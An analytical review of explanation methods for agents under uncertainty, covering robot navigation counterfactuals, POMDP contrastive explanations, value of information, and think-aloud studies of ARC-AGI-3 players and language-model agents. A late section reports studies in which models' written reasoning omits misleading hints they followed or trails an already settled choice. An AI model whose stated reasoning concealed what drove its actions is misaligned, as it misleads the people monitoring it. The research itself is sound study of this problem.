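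*Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) answers this question by finding a change in the robot's predictions that would have reversed its choice. For example, the robot might have followed the hallway if it had predicted a 10% chance, instead of 90%, that the classroom led to the goal, and a 95% chance, instead of 75%, that the hallway did.

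### How the planner scores an opening

The robot sees its surroundings accurately, but only within sensor range and where nothing blocks the view. Its map therefore has openings, such as doorways, beyond which it knows nothing. The planner assumes that exploring an opening either leads to the goal or ends in a dead end, in which case the robot turns back. For each opening a, a neural network uses a panoramic image to predict three quantities:

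- P_S(a), the probability that the opening leads to the goal;
- R_S(a), the distance still to travel if it does;
- R_E(a), the distance spent exploring and turning back if it does not.

The expected distance for trying opening a first is

Q(b, a) = D(b, a) + P_S(a) R_S(a) + (1 − P_S(a)) [R_E(a) + min Q(b′, a′)]

D is the distance to the opening through known space. In b′, the robot stands at opening a and knows that a is a dead end. The minimum is over the remaining openings. Q is a distance here, so the robot picks the opening with the lowest Q.

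Suppose the classroom and the hallway are each 5 m from the robot and 10 m from each other. If the route it tries works, the robot has 100 m to go. If the route doesn't work, the robot travels 20 m in the classroom or 120 m in the hallway before finding out. If both fail, a 300 m detour is certain to succeed. These distances are invented, but the first and last rows below use the probabilities from the example above.

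| Chance for the classroom | Chance for the hallway | Classroom first | Hallway first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 116 m | 143 m |
| 41% | 75% | 170 m | 170 m |
| 90% | 97.5% | 109 m | 109 m |
| 84% | 96% | 112 m | 112 m |
| 10% | 95% | 146 m | 121 m |

With its original predictions, the robot enters the classroom because it expects to save 27 m. In the three middle rows, its two options tie, and any further change in the same direction would send it down the hallway.

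### Finding a change that reverses the choice

Stein's method starts from the difference

ΔQ = Q(b, expected action) − Q(b, chosen action)

which is positive as long as the robot prefers its own choice. The method adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces ΔQ fastest, and recalculates the predictions after every step. It stops when ΔQ reaches zero. A set of sentence templates then turns the changes in the predictions into an explanation.

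In one of Stein's simulated mazes, a green path on the floor marks the only route to the goal, but a poorly trained robot heads for a different opening. According to the explanation, the robot would have followed the green path if it had given its chosen opening a 36% chance of leading to the goal instead of 98%, and the green path 94% instead of 86%, along with small changes to two distances. The correct probability for the chosen opening was zero, but the search stopped at 36% because that was enough to reverse the choice. The 36% therefore shows how much the robot's estimate had to change for it to choose differently, not what the estimate should have been.

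Stein does not prove that the result is the smallest change that would have reversed the choice. The smallest change may also point to the wrong fault. In the table, reversing the choice takes a change of 49 percentage points if only the classroom's probability changes, or 22.5 if only the hallway's does. The smallest combined change (by straight-line distance) lowers the classroom's probability by about 6 points and raises the hallway's by 21. A developer who read that explanation would look for a fault in the hallway estimate, even if the robot's real mistake was to expect a way through the classroom.

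With a dozen openings, the robot makes 36 predictions, too many for a useful explanation. Stein therefore reports only the four that contribute most to the first reduction in ΔQ, and prevents the search from using the others to reduce it further. The other predictions still shift, because they share the same network weights. If a developer changed only the four reported numbers, the robot might still enter the classroom.

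### Using explanations to correct the robot

Stein trains the robot with nearly the same procedure. At each decision in a recorded journey, an oracle that can see the whole map identifies the best opening. Training then takes one step towards an explanation of why the robot did not choose that opening. If these steps contained too little information to correct bad choices, we would expect the trained robot to navigate badly.

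Stein compared four planners on 1,000 new journeys in each of two simulated environments, the mazes and a set of buildings based on more than 100 real floor plans:

| Planner | Average distance, mazes | Average distance, buildings |
|---|---|---|
| No learning; assumes unseen space is empty | 19.45 | 46.70 |
| Learning without explanation steps | 19.17 | 44.34 |
| Explanation steps using all predictions | 14.94 | 43.52 |
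| Explanation steps using four predictions | 14.94 | 42.46 |

With four predictions, the reductions from the first planner are 23.2% and 9.1%. The maze result is weaker evidence for the explanation steps than it looks. Stein notes that ordinary training on whether each opening leads to the goal is enough for good performance in the maze, so he reduced the weight of that training by a factor of 40 to let the explanation steps make a difference. He did not reduce it for the buildings, where the explanation steps improved on ordinary learning by only 4.2%. Stein trained each version once, so some of that improvement could be chance.

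A second experiment tested single explanations. Stein took the 50 building journeys in which the trained robot did worst compared with the planner that doesn't learn. At the start of each journey's longest stretch of bad choices, the robot generated an explanation for not taking the oracle's route, then kept the altered network for the rest of the journey. When the search for an explanation could use only four predictions, the average distance fell from 124.24 to 93.77, and 37 of the 50 corrections succeeded. When it could use all predictions, the average fell to 92.81, and 43 succeeded. Most of the difference arose because the four-prediction search got stuck more often before reversing the choice.

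Even the corrected robot travelled further than the planner without learning, which averaged 85.05 on these journeys. The experiment also lacks a control in which the robot's network changes at random. On journeys chosen because they went so badly, almost any change of route might have helped. (The paper's figure of a 12.7% total saving adds two percentages with different bases. The averages give about 12.3%.)

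Stein's planner also assumes that the unexplored space contains no loops, so it can undervalue routes that would connect. Training may compensate by making the network predict probabilities that are too high. The robot would then navigate better, but an observer who read "90%" in an explanation as an unbiased estimate would be misled.

### Comparing the robot's policy with a route the user draws

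Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, leave the robot's beliefs alone and ask what the observer's alternative would have achieved. The observer draws a route on a screen. The method treats it as a fixed sequence of actions and compares it with the robot's policy by how often each is expected to produce certain outcomes, or features. These counts are called feature expectations:

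μ^π(b₀) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(bₜ, aₜ)]

Here φ lists the probability, under the belief, that each feature is present. If α lists the reward for each feature, the value of a policy π is α · μ^π. An explanation can therefore separate how much an outcome is worth from how often it happens.

In the demonstration, a robot searches a grid for a missing person who is equally likely to be in any cell. Finding the person earns 500, and visiting a cell of interest in one corner earns 3. The robot finds the person in a neighbouring corner. The observer then asks why it did not go straight up to the cell of interest and across to the person. On this occasion that route would have been better, with a discounted reward of 334 compared with the robot's 270. But the robot did not know where the person was. Averaged over every possible location, the results are:

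| | Finding the person | Visiting the cell of interest | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.731 | 0.036 | 365.6 |
| Observer's route | 0.296 | 0.684 | 150.1 |

The total values follow from the counts and the two rewards. The counts are discounted, so they depend on how soon the robot finds the person as well as how often. Kraske and colleagues' suggestion to tell the observer that the robot's policy finds the person about twice as often is therefore not quite accurate. The published figures fit a 5 × 5 grid and a discount factor of 0.95. The observer's route passes through 9 of the 25 cells, so a robot following it finds the person 36% of the time, and discounting reduces this to 0.296.

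In a second example, the observer asks why the robot did not visit a more valuable cell in the far corner. The robot's battery lasts 12 moves, but the corner is 8 moves away and the robot has to get back. The comparison shows that neither plan reaches the cell. This answer is more useful than one based on a change of belief, since no belief about the missing person would make the trip possible.

The comparison is unfair to the observer in that the drawn route ignores all sensor readings, whereas a person who drew it would probably leave it if a reading suggested that the missing person was nearby. The gap of 215.5 between the totals therefore combines the effects of choosing a worse route and never reacting to information. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that real users would change their plans. One remedy would be to force only the first few moves of the observer's route and let the robot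 act optimally afterwards. If most of the gap disappeared, the route would have been a reasonable start.

### A planner that learns what looking is worth

Stein's original planner assigns no value to anything the robot might learn in a dead end. If the classroom contained a floor plan of the building, the formula would count only the distance in and out, so an explanation based on it could not give "to look for a map" as the reason for entering.

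Arnob and Stein (2024), in *Active Information Gathering for Long-Horizon Navigation Under Uncertainty*, add the missing term. They replace R_E(a) in the formula with

R_E(a) − V_I(a)

where V_I(a) is the distance that the robot expects to save later by knowing what lies beyond the opening. In the last row of the classroom example, the robot chooses the hallway because this saves 25 m. If the classroom has a floor plan worth more than about 29 m in avoided wrong turns, the new planner enters the classroom first.

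A second network learns to predict V_I from practice journeys. At each step of a journey, Arnob and Stein calculate how much closer to the goal the robot would have moved if it could have seen the region beyond an opening, then add up these differences. For example, a robot might wander 250 m to reach a goal 100 m away. If seeing the region would have let it take the shortest way at every step, the differences add up to 250 − 100 = 150 m, which is the distance wasted. If seeing the region would have revealed less than this, the sum is only an approximation, because an informed robot would soon have left the route used in the calculation.

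They tested the planner in three simulated environments. In the first two, an out-of-the-way area shows the colour of the hallway that leads to the goal. In the third, entering one room reveals a map of the whole building.

| Environment | No learning | Learning without V_I | Learning with V_I | Always seeks the map first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small intersection | 133.59 | 107.82 | 93.84 | – |
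| Ring of offices | 542.64 | 310.57 | 196.65 | – |
| Parallel hallways | 252.35 | 253.95 | 228.11 | 257.99 |

The paper's headline reductions in average distance, 63.76% and 36.68%, come from the ring of offices, where the new planner is compared with the first two. The gains in the parallel hallways are much smaller. The paper reports them as 10.62% and 11.33%, but it divides by the new planner's distance. Dividing by the competitor's distance, as is usual, gives 9.6% and 10.2%. For the small intersection, the paper reports a 36.9% improvement over the planner without learning, but its averages give about 30%.

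The parallel hallways provide the best evidence that the robot weighs information against the trip to get it. A robot that always looked for the map first did worse than one that never planned to look for it. A robot using the new planner did better than both. When it started close to the goal, it set off towards the map room but soon turned back.

SIP calculates the value of information to explain an existing policy, whereas this planner uses its estimate to choose where to go. A high V_I can therefore directly cause a detour, and a developer can check this by setting V_I to zero and seeing whether the robot still enters the room. Arnob and Stein do not generate explanations, but V_I could be added to the three predictions in Stein's method. The robot could then answer that it would have followed the hallway if it had expected the floor plan to save less than 29 m.

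*Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains a more recent kind of network, designed to put extra weight on reducing uncertainty before going for the reward. The network also produces maps that highlight both rewarding and informative places, so an observer could see whether the robot entered a room because of what it might learn there.

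### Which answer helps a person?

| Approach | Question it answers | Tested on users? |
|---|---|---|
| Stein's change of belief | What would the robot have had to believe to take the hallway? | No |
| Kraske and colleagues' comparison | What would taking the hallway have achieved on average? | No |
| Arnob and Stein's V_I | How much distance would knowing what is in the classroom save? | No |

Stein leaves tests with people to future work, and Kraske and colleagues wrote their example explanations by hand. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) provides the nearest evidence. It analyses the results of 91 people who searched a maze for buried treasure while simulated drones scanned it and recommended where to go. When a recommendation changed, some participants saw the expected results of the old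 and new paths, such as the number of treasures. Others saw the drones' estimates of how likely each place was to hold a treasure. A third group saw no justification.

| Justification | Moves that followed the advice | Treasures found | Seconds per move when a justification was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected results | 83.1% | 8.89 | 1.70 |
| Drones' beliefs | 73.0% | 7.38 | 2.93 |
| None | 70.5% | 6.32 | 1.85 |

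Participants who saw expected results followed the advice more often and found more treasure than the other two groups. Showing the drones' beliefs made no statistically significant difference to either measure compared with giving no justification, but people who saw them took longer over their moves. This favours explanations like those of Kraske and colleagues for getting people to follow good advice, but it does not show that people understood the drones better. The advice in this game was usually right, and the same persuasive sentence could do harm if the advice were wrong. An auditor looking for a robot's mistake may find its beliefs more useful, even if they take longer to read.

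*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tests contrastive explanations on a different kind of agent, which chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones and increased participants' trust and their self-rated understanding of the system. In some scenarios, however, people who got no explanation were more confident that the system was behaving correctly than people who got a full one. An explanation that contrasts the action with something the user never expected is of little use, so the paper recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind. Stein's method and the drawn routes both allow this.

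The timing of an explanation also matters. Luebbers and colleagues estimated how valuable a justification would be to a person from how far the new advice differed, in route and reward, from what that person probably expected. They gave a justification only when this value exceeded the burden of reading it. Ten graduate students in robotics and human–computer interaction watched recorded games and rated how useful a justification would be at each point. They gave the chosen moments an average of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.74 for every fourth turn and 2.34 for every turn.

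## People and language-model agents in unfamiliar games

SIP works on a copy of the agent's decision model. Nobody has such a copy for a person playing an unfamiliar video game, or for an agent built on a language model, which picks its moves by generating text. But people can talk while they play, and language-model agents usually write out some reasoning before they act. Researchers can try to infer the purpose of an action from these words.

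In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) tried this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that test how well people and AI systems learn unexplained rules. According to *Schema* (2026), each of the 25 public games has six to ten levels, shown as grids of 64 × 64 coloured squares. The player has up to seven actions and must find out what they do and how to win.

### Sorting play by purpose

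Liu and colleagues paid people to play online and say aloud everything they were thinking. A reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. The analysis covers 144 completed games by 64 people, with 136,876 actions in total. For comparison, they collected 250 public runs by language-model agents on the same games. The model played directly in 100 of these runs and had a harness in the other 150. A harness is software that helps a model keep notes, plan or work out the rules.

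Actions alone are ambiguous, since someone who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a mistaken belief. Liu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, use the player's words and what happened on the screen to label sequences of actions. One player planned to eat some enemies and did so, which counts as pursuing a goal. Another clicked on new purple objects without knowing what they were, which counts as gathering information. A third tried to connect some shapes, saying they would "try and see what happens", which counts as both.

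| Purpose | People | Successful model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal | 47.2% | 57.1% |
| Gathering information | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Both | 28.4% | 30.5% |
| Total | 84.7% | 99.5% |

The paper does not explain the missing 15.3% of human actions. If we leave them out, people pursued goals alone in 55.7% of the remaining actions and models in 57.4%, so the difference in the first row shrinks from ten points to less than two.

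The study also divides the actions that had an information purpose, including those that served a goal as well:

| Kind of information-seeking | People | Successful model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Following up a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| A combination of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Not enough evidence to say | 0.3% | – |

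One player went through two of these in a single game. They guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport their character, drew it, and checked where the character ended up. Later the character arrived somewhere unexpected, so the player tried other patterns and began to suspect that the character's size mattered.

Liu and colleagues conclude that people explore without a hypothesis more often than models do, but this depends on what the combined stretches contain. If they all include some exploration without a hypothesis, the models' share could be as high as 46.2%, compared with about 41% for people. Longer stretches are also more likely to contain several kinds of information-seeking, so the difference may partly reflect how the labelling divided the two sets of records.

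### The large mixed category

People were seeking information in 37.5% of their actions, and in three quarters of those they were also pursuing a goal. A researcher who allowed only two labels would report that people sought information in 9.1% of their actions if the mixed actions counted as goal pursuit, or 37.5% if they counted as information seeking. For models, the figures would be 11.9% and 42.4%. These gaps are much larger than any difference between people and models in the first table.

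The label "both" can also describe two situations. Every action in a stretch may serve both purposes, as when a player joins two shapes partly to see whether they fit, or the stretch may contain nine moves towards a goal and one test. Labelling shorter stretches would separate the purposes in the second situation but not in the first.

When an action advances a player's goal and also provides information, the player's words can suggest that both effects matter, but not how much each is worth.

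### How reliable are the labels?

One author reviewed a small sample of 30 labelled stretches and agreed with every label. If 10% of all labels were wrong, a random sample of 30 would still contain no errors about 4% of the time. A 10% error rate would matter for a category that covers only 9.1% of human actions. The paper also doesn't report whether two people labelling the same stretches independently would agree.

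Other research suggests that this kind of labelling is difficult. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to classify 3,000 decisions by software agents as critical, exploratory or noisy (unproductive). The best general-purpose model scored 59.9% on macro-F1, a measure that gives each category equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. That task was harder in one respect, because the models had to judge each decision before seeing its result, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol could see what happened next. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the models tested.

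The choice of players also limits the conclusions. People had to finish a practice game within ten minutes to enter the study, and the analysis includes only games they completed. The model shares likewise come only from successful runs. Without the failures, we cannot tell whether players who sought more information were more likely to win. The human shares may also reflect the instructions, which told players that they needed to experiment and that detailed explanations mattered more than speed.

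Liu and colleagues found 593 mistaken conclusions about the rules in 119 successful model runs, but only 15 in the 144 human games. They suggest that these counts may exaggerate how much more often models are wrong, because models write down beliefs in their notes and code, where a reader can check them, while people leave many of theirs unspoken.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the games with two harnesses. With one that preserves more of its reasoning between moves, it completed all 25 games, but its public records showed that it had recognised only 41.2% of the rules it could have met. With the standard harness it completed 12 games, and the figure was 77.5%. The amount of recorded evidence that Astra understood the rules was therefore a poor guide to its success, and someone reading only the records might have concluded that it understood the games less well with the first harness.

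### Does written reasoning cause the action?

Even a correct reading of an agent's words may misidentify its purpose if the words did not lead to the action. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this with a game where the player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average rewards. A good player tries enough buttons to find the best one. Google's Gemma 2 models wrote correct reasoning 87% of the time, but even when their reasoning was correct, they mostly pressed the button that had done best so far (the paper gives 64% in one place and 58% in another). A label based on the reasoning would often have credited them with exploration they did not do.

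Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied when an agent's choice forms during its reasoning. An agent based on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose a direction, and recorded the probability of each direction. In half of 1,276 decisions, the most probable direction stopped changing before 49% of the reasoning was complete. When the agent also stated a choice in its reasoning, the most probable direction had nearly always settled before then, typically 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier.

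The reasoning text can still affect the agent's choice. Okcu and colleagues also took the beginning of the reasoning from one decision and attached it to another situation in which the agent had chosen differently. The agent then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that went with the transplanted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its own original action. Adding a single sentence that recommended the second-choice action could also change the agent's choice. It always did so when the agent gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95.

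Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found a similar effect in a task that requires keeping track of changes. The agent had to move unlocked files to an archive without touching locked ones. Messages occasionally reported that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, 1.4% to 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file, compared with 22.8% when it did not reason. Replacing the reasoning with dots of the same length did not give this benefit. When the agent was given reasoning written for a history with one lock in the opposite state, it followed that reasoning rather than its own history.

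Together, these experiments suggest that reasoning can influence an agent's action without fully or accurately explaining the action's purpose. Text written after the agent has settled on a choice is the least trustworthy. In tests on mathematics problems, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that this later text seemed to have no effect on the final answer. If an agent writes "I will test this" after that point, the sentence may only describe a decision it had already made.

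The text can also leave out something that affected the decision. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints. In 11.8% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, neither its reasoning nor its answer mentioned the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argued that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false, since models mention some kinds of hint more often when they get more attempts. But an omitted reason can still mislead an observer about an agent's purpose as much as a false one can.

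None of these experiments used the ARC-AGI-3 agents, and most used much smaller models. The experiments show that the problem exists, but not how many labels in the think-aloud study it affects.

### Three ways to prepare for a decision

*Before Agents Decide*, by a different Liu and colleagues, proposes that designers treat information-seeking as a skill in its own right. It divides epistemic actions into three kinds:

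- **Acquiring** missing evidence, for example by searching or asking the user a question.
- **Transforming** evidence the agent already has, for example by drawing a diagram or breaking a total into its parts.
- **Probing** a system to produce evidence that does not exist yet, for example by changing one condition and watching the response.

Most hypothesis tests in ARC-AGI-3 are probes. Transforming has no value in a POMDP, but it can help a language model, just as turning a piece on the screen may help a Tetris player.

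To choose among these actions, the paper uses a standard rule. The agent should pick the epistemic action e with the highest value of

E[V(I_e)] − c(e)

where I_e is the evidence it would have after e, V is the expected value of the decision it would then make, and c(e) is the price of the action. Deciding immediately is also an option, with a price of zero. The rule can rank only the actions that the designer has made available. An agent that can search but cannot run an experiment will never choose to run one, however well it estimates the value of information.

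The paper also recommends that designers record the decision the agent faced, the evidence it had before and after each action, and what it expected to learn. This would help an observer because the expectation is recorded before the result is known. But the expectation is still the agent's own statement, so it raises the same doubts as other written reasoning.

The paper reports no experiments but proposes a test. One group of agents would be told which epistemic action they need, and another would have the same action available without being told when to use it. If the first group did better, the second group's difficulty would be recognising what it needed to find out rather than carrying out the action.

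### An agent with a separate phase for finding out

*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) introduces InfoSeeker, an agent designed to separate gathering information from pursuing its goal. It first prompts a language model to plan actions that test its understanding of the environment. Before the first attempt, this prompt includes an instruction not to pursue the goal yet. InfoSeeker then uses a second prompt to have the model summarise what it learned, and a third to have it plan how to complete the task. If the plan fails, the cycle starts again.

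They tested InfoSeeker on simulated tasks in which something was wrong that the agent had not been told about. For example, a robot arm always landed slightly to one side of its target, or the labels on paint tubes were incorrect. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed within 100 steps, compared with the best of four other planning methods on each task:

| Hidden problem | Best other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash | InfoSeeker, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Best other method, GPT-4o | InfoSeeker, GPT-4o |
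|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm misses by a fixed distance | 6 | 80 | 12 | 22 |
| Mixing container already holds paint | 60 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong labels on paint tubes | 6 | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| Robot's controls are reversed | 18 | 46 | 8 | 44 |
| Unknown block in storage, one stack | 22 | 62 | 20 | 34 |
| Unknown block in storage, several stacks | 36 | 34 | 50 | 26 |

The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from the robot-arm task with Gemini. The average gain over the six rows is 28 points with Gemini and about 11 with GPT-4o. InfoSeeker did worse than the best of the other methods at building several stacks. Fang and Ke found that InfoSeeker's most common error, especially in that task, was drawing the wrong conclusion from its observations.

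Two further tests indicate that the information-seeking itself helps. On the single-stack task, the other methods received the same warning as InfoSeeker that they might have misunderstood the environment, but the best of them completed only 28%, compared with InfoSeeker's 62%. On the same task with a larger budget of 310 steps, a plain planner succeeded 42% of the time, and adding only the information-seeking phase raised this to 82%. This comparison is better evidence than an agent's own explanation because it measures performance with and without the behaviour.

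However, an action in any phase can serve more than one purpose. An action in the first phase can happen to bring the robot closer to its goal, and a failed plan in the last phase also reveals something about the environment. Fang and Ke control what the agent is asked to do, so an observer still has to test a particular step to learn why the agent took it.

### What VoI and IoI would require

Okcu and colleagues calculated a value of information for their agent. They trained classifiers to read its beliefs from the network's internal activity, and used its choices to estimate which squares it preferred. The value of knowing the true state rose from 0.21 before reasoning to 0.31 afterwards. But the agent could see the whole grid, including its own position, at every step, so it had little to find out. On states they had not been trained on, the classifiers identified the agent's exact position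 only 13.1% of the time after reasoning. Much of the uncertainty may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the agent.

A more direct approach would be to tell the agent a hidden fact and see what changes. This requires a list of such facts, many repeated runs and a score for the task.

Liu and colleagues have listed 354 rules of the 25 games, such as "clicking a green support removes it". A researcher could give the agent a hidden fact by adding one of these rules to its instructions. The agent must not already know the rule. In the think-aloud study, people recognised 4.0% of rules before seeing them operate, and models recognised between 5.6% and 13.2%. A second group of runs should receive an irrelevant fact of similar length, in case any extra text changes the agent's behaviour.

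*Algebraic World Model* (2026) explains that ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the agent took, then squaring the result. An unfinished level scores zero. Suppose the baseline is 40 actions, and an agent that lacks a certain fact finishes in 50 actions half the time and otherwise never finishes. Its average score is 0.5 × (40 / 50)² = 0.32. If it always finishes in 50 actions once it knows the fact, its average score is 0.64, so the fact is worth 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32.

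Because the researcher reveals only what is true, this is the actual gain in this game and can expose a confident mistake. Calculating VoI as Mahmud and colleagues define it requires an agent with an explicit belief. *Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each place where a household object might be and updates these probabilities as it searches.

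A small gain may also mean that the agent failed to use the fact. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave agents an accurate table of all the locks but no chance to reason, the table helped them less than their own reasoning did.

The influence of information (IoI) compares how likely a behaviour is when the agent has a fact and when it doesn't. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as deterministic, so a researcher can return to a position by replaying the same moves and let the agent choose again. If the agent clicks a purple object in 60 of 100 samples without the fact and in 15 of 100 with it, the IoI is log₂(0.60 / 0.15) = 2 bits, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.7 bits.

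A long sequence of moves may never occur twice, so the researcher would have to measure each move separately and add up the scores. For 20 moves, with 100 samples of each in both conditions, this takes 4,000 samples. The agent must also write new reasoning each time, because if the researcher added the fact but kept the old reasoning, the agent might follow it, as it did in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment.

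Dividing the credit among facts would take many more runs. Each game has about 14 listed rules, and 14 rules form 16,384 groups, each of which needs its own set of runs. A researcher would have to estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of orders, or reveal only a few rules.

People remember what they have tried, so researchers can't sample one person's choice a hundred times. They could tell one randomly chosen group of players a rule and not tell another group, then compare the groups' scores and first moves. This would measure how the information affects players in general, but it wouldn't explain why one person clicked on the purple object.

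As in the tiger problem, a high IoI would show only that the action depends on what the agent doesn't know. The researcher could test whether the agent clicks in order to learn by telling it that the screen will stay frozen for the rest of the level and checking whether it still clicks.
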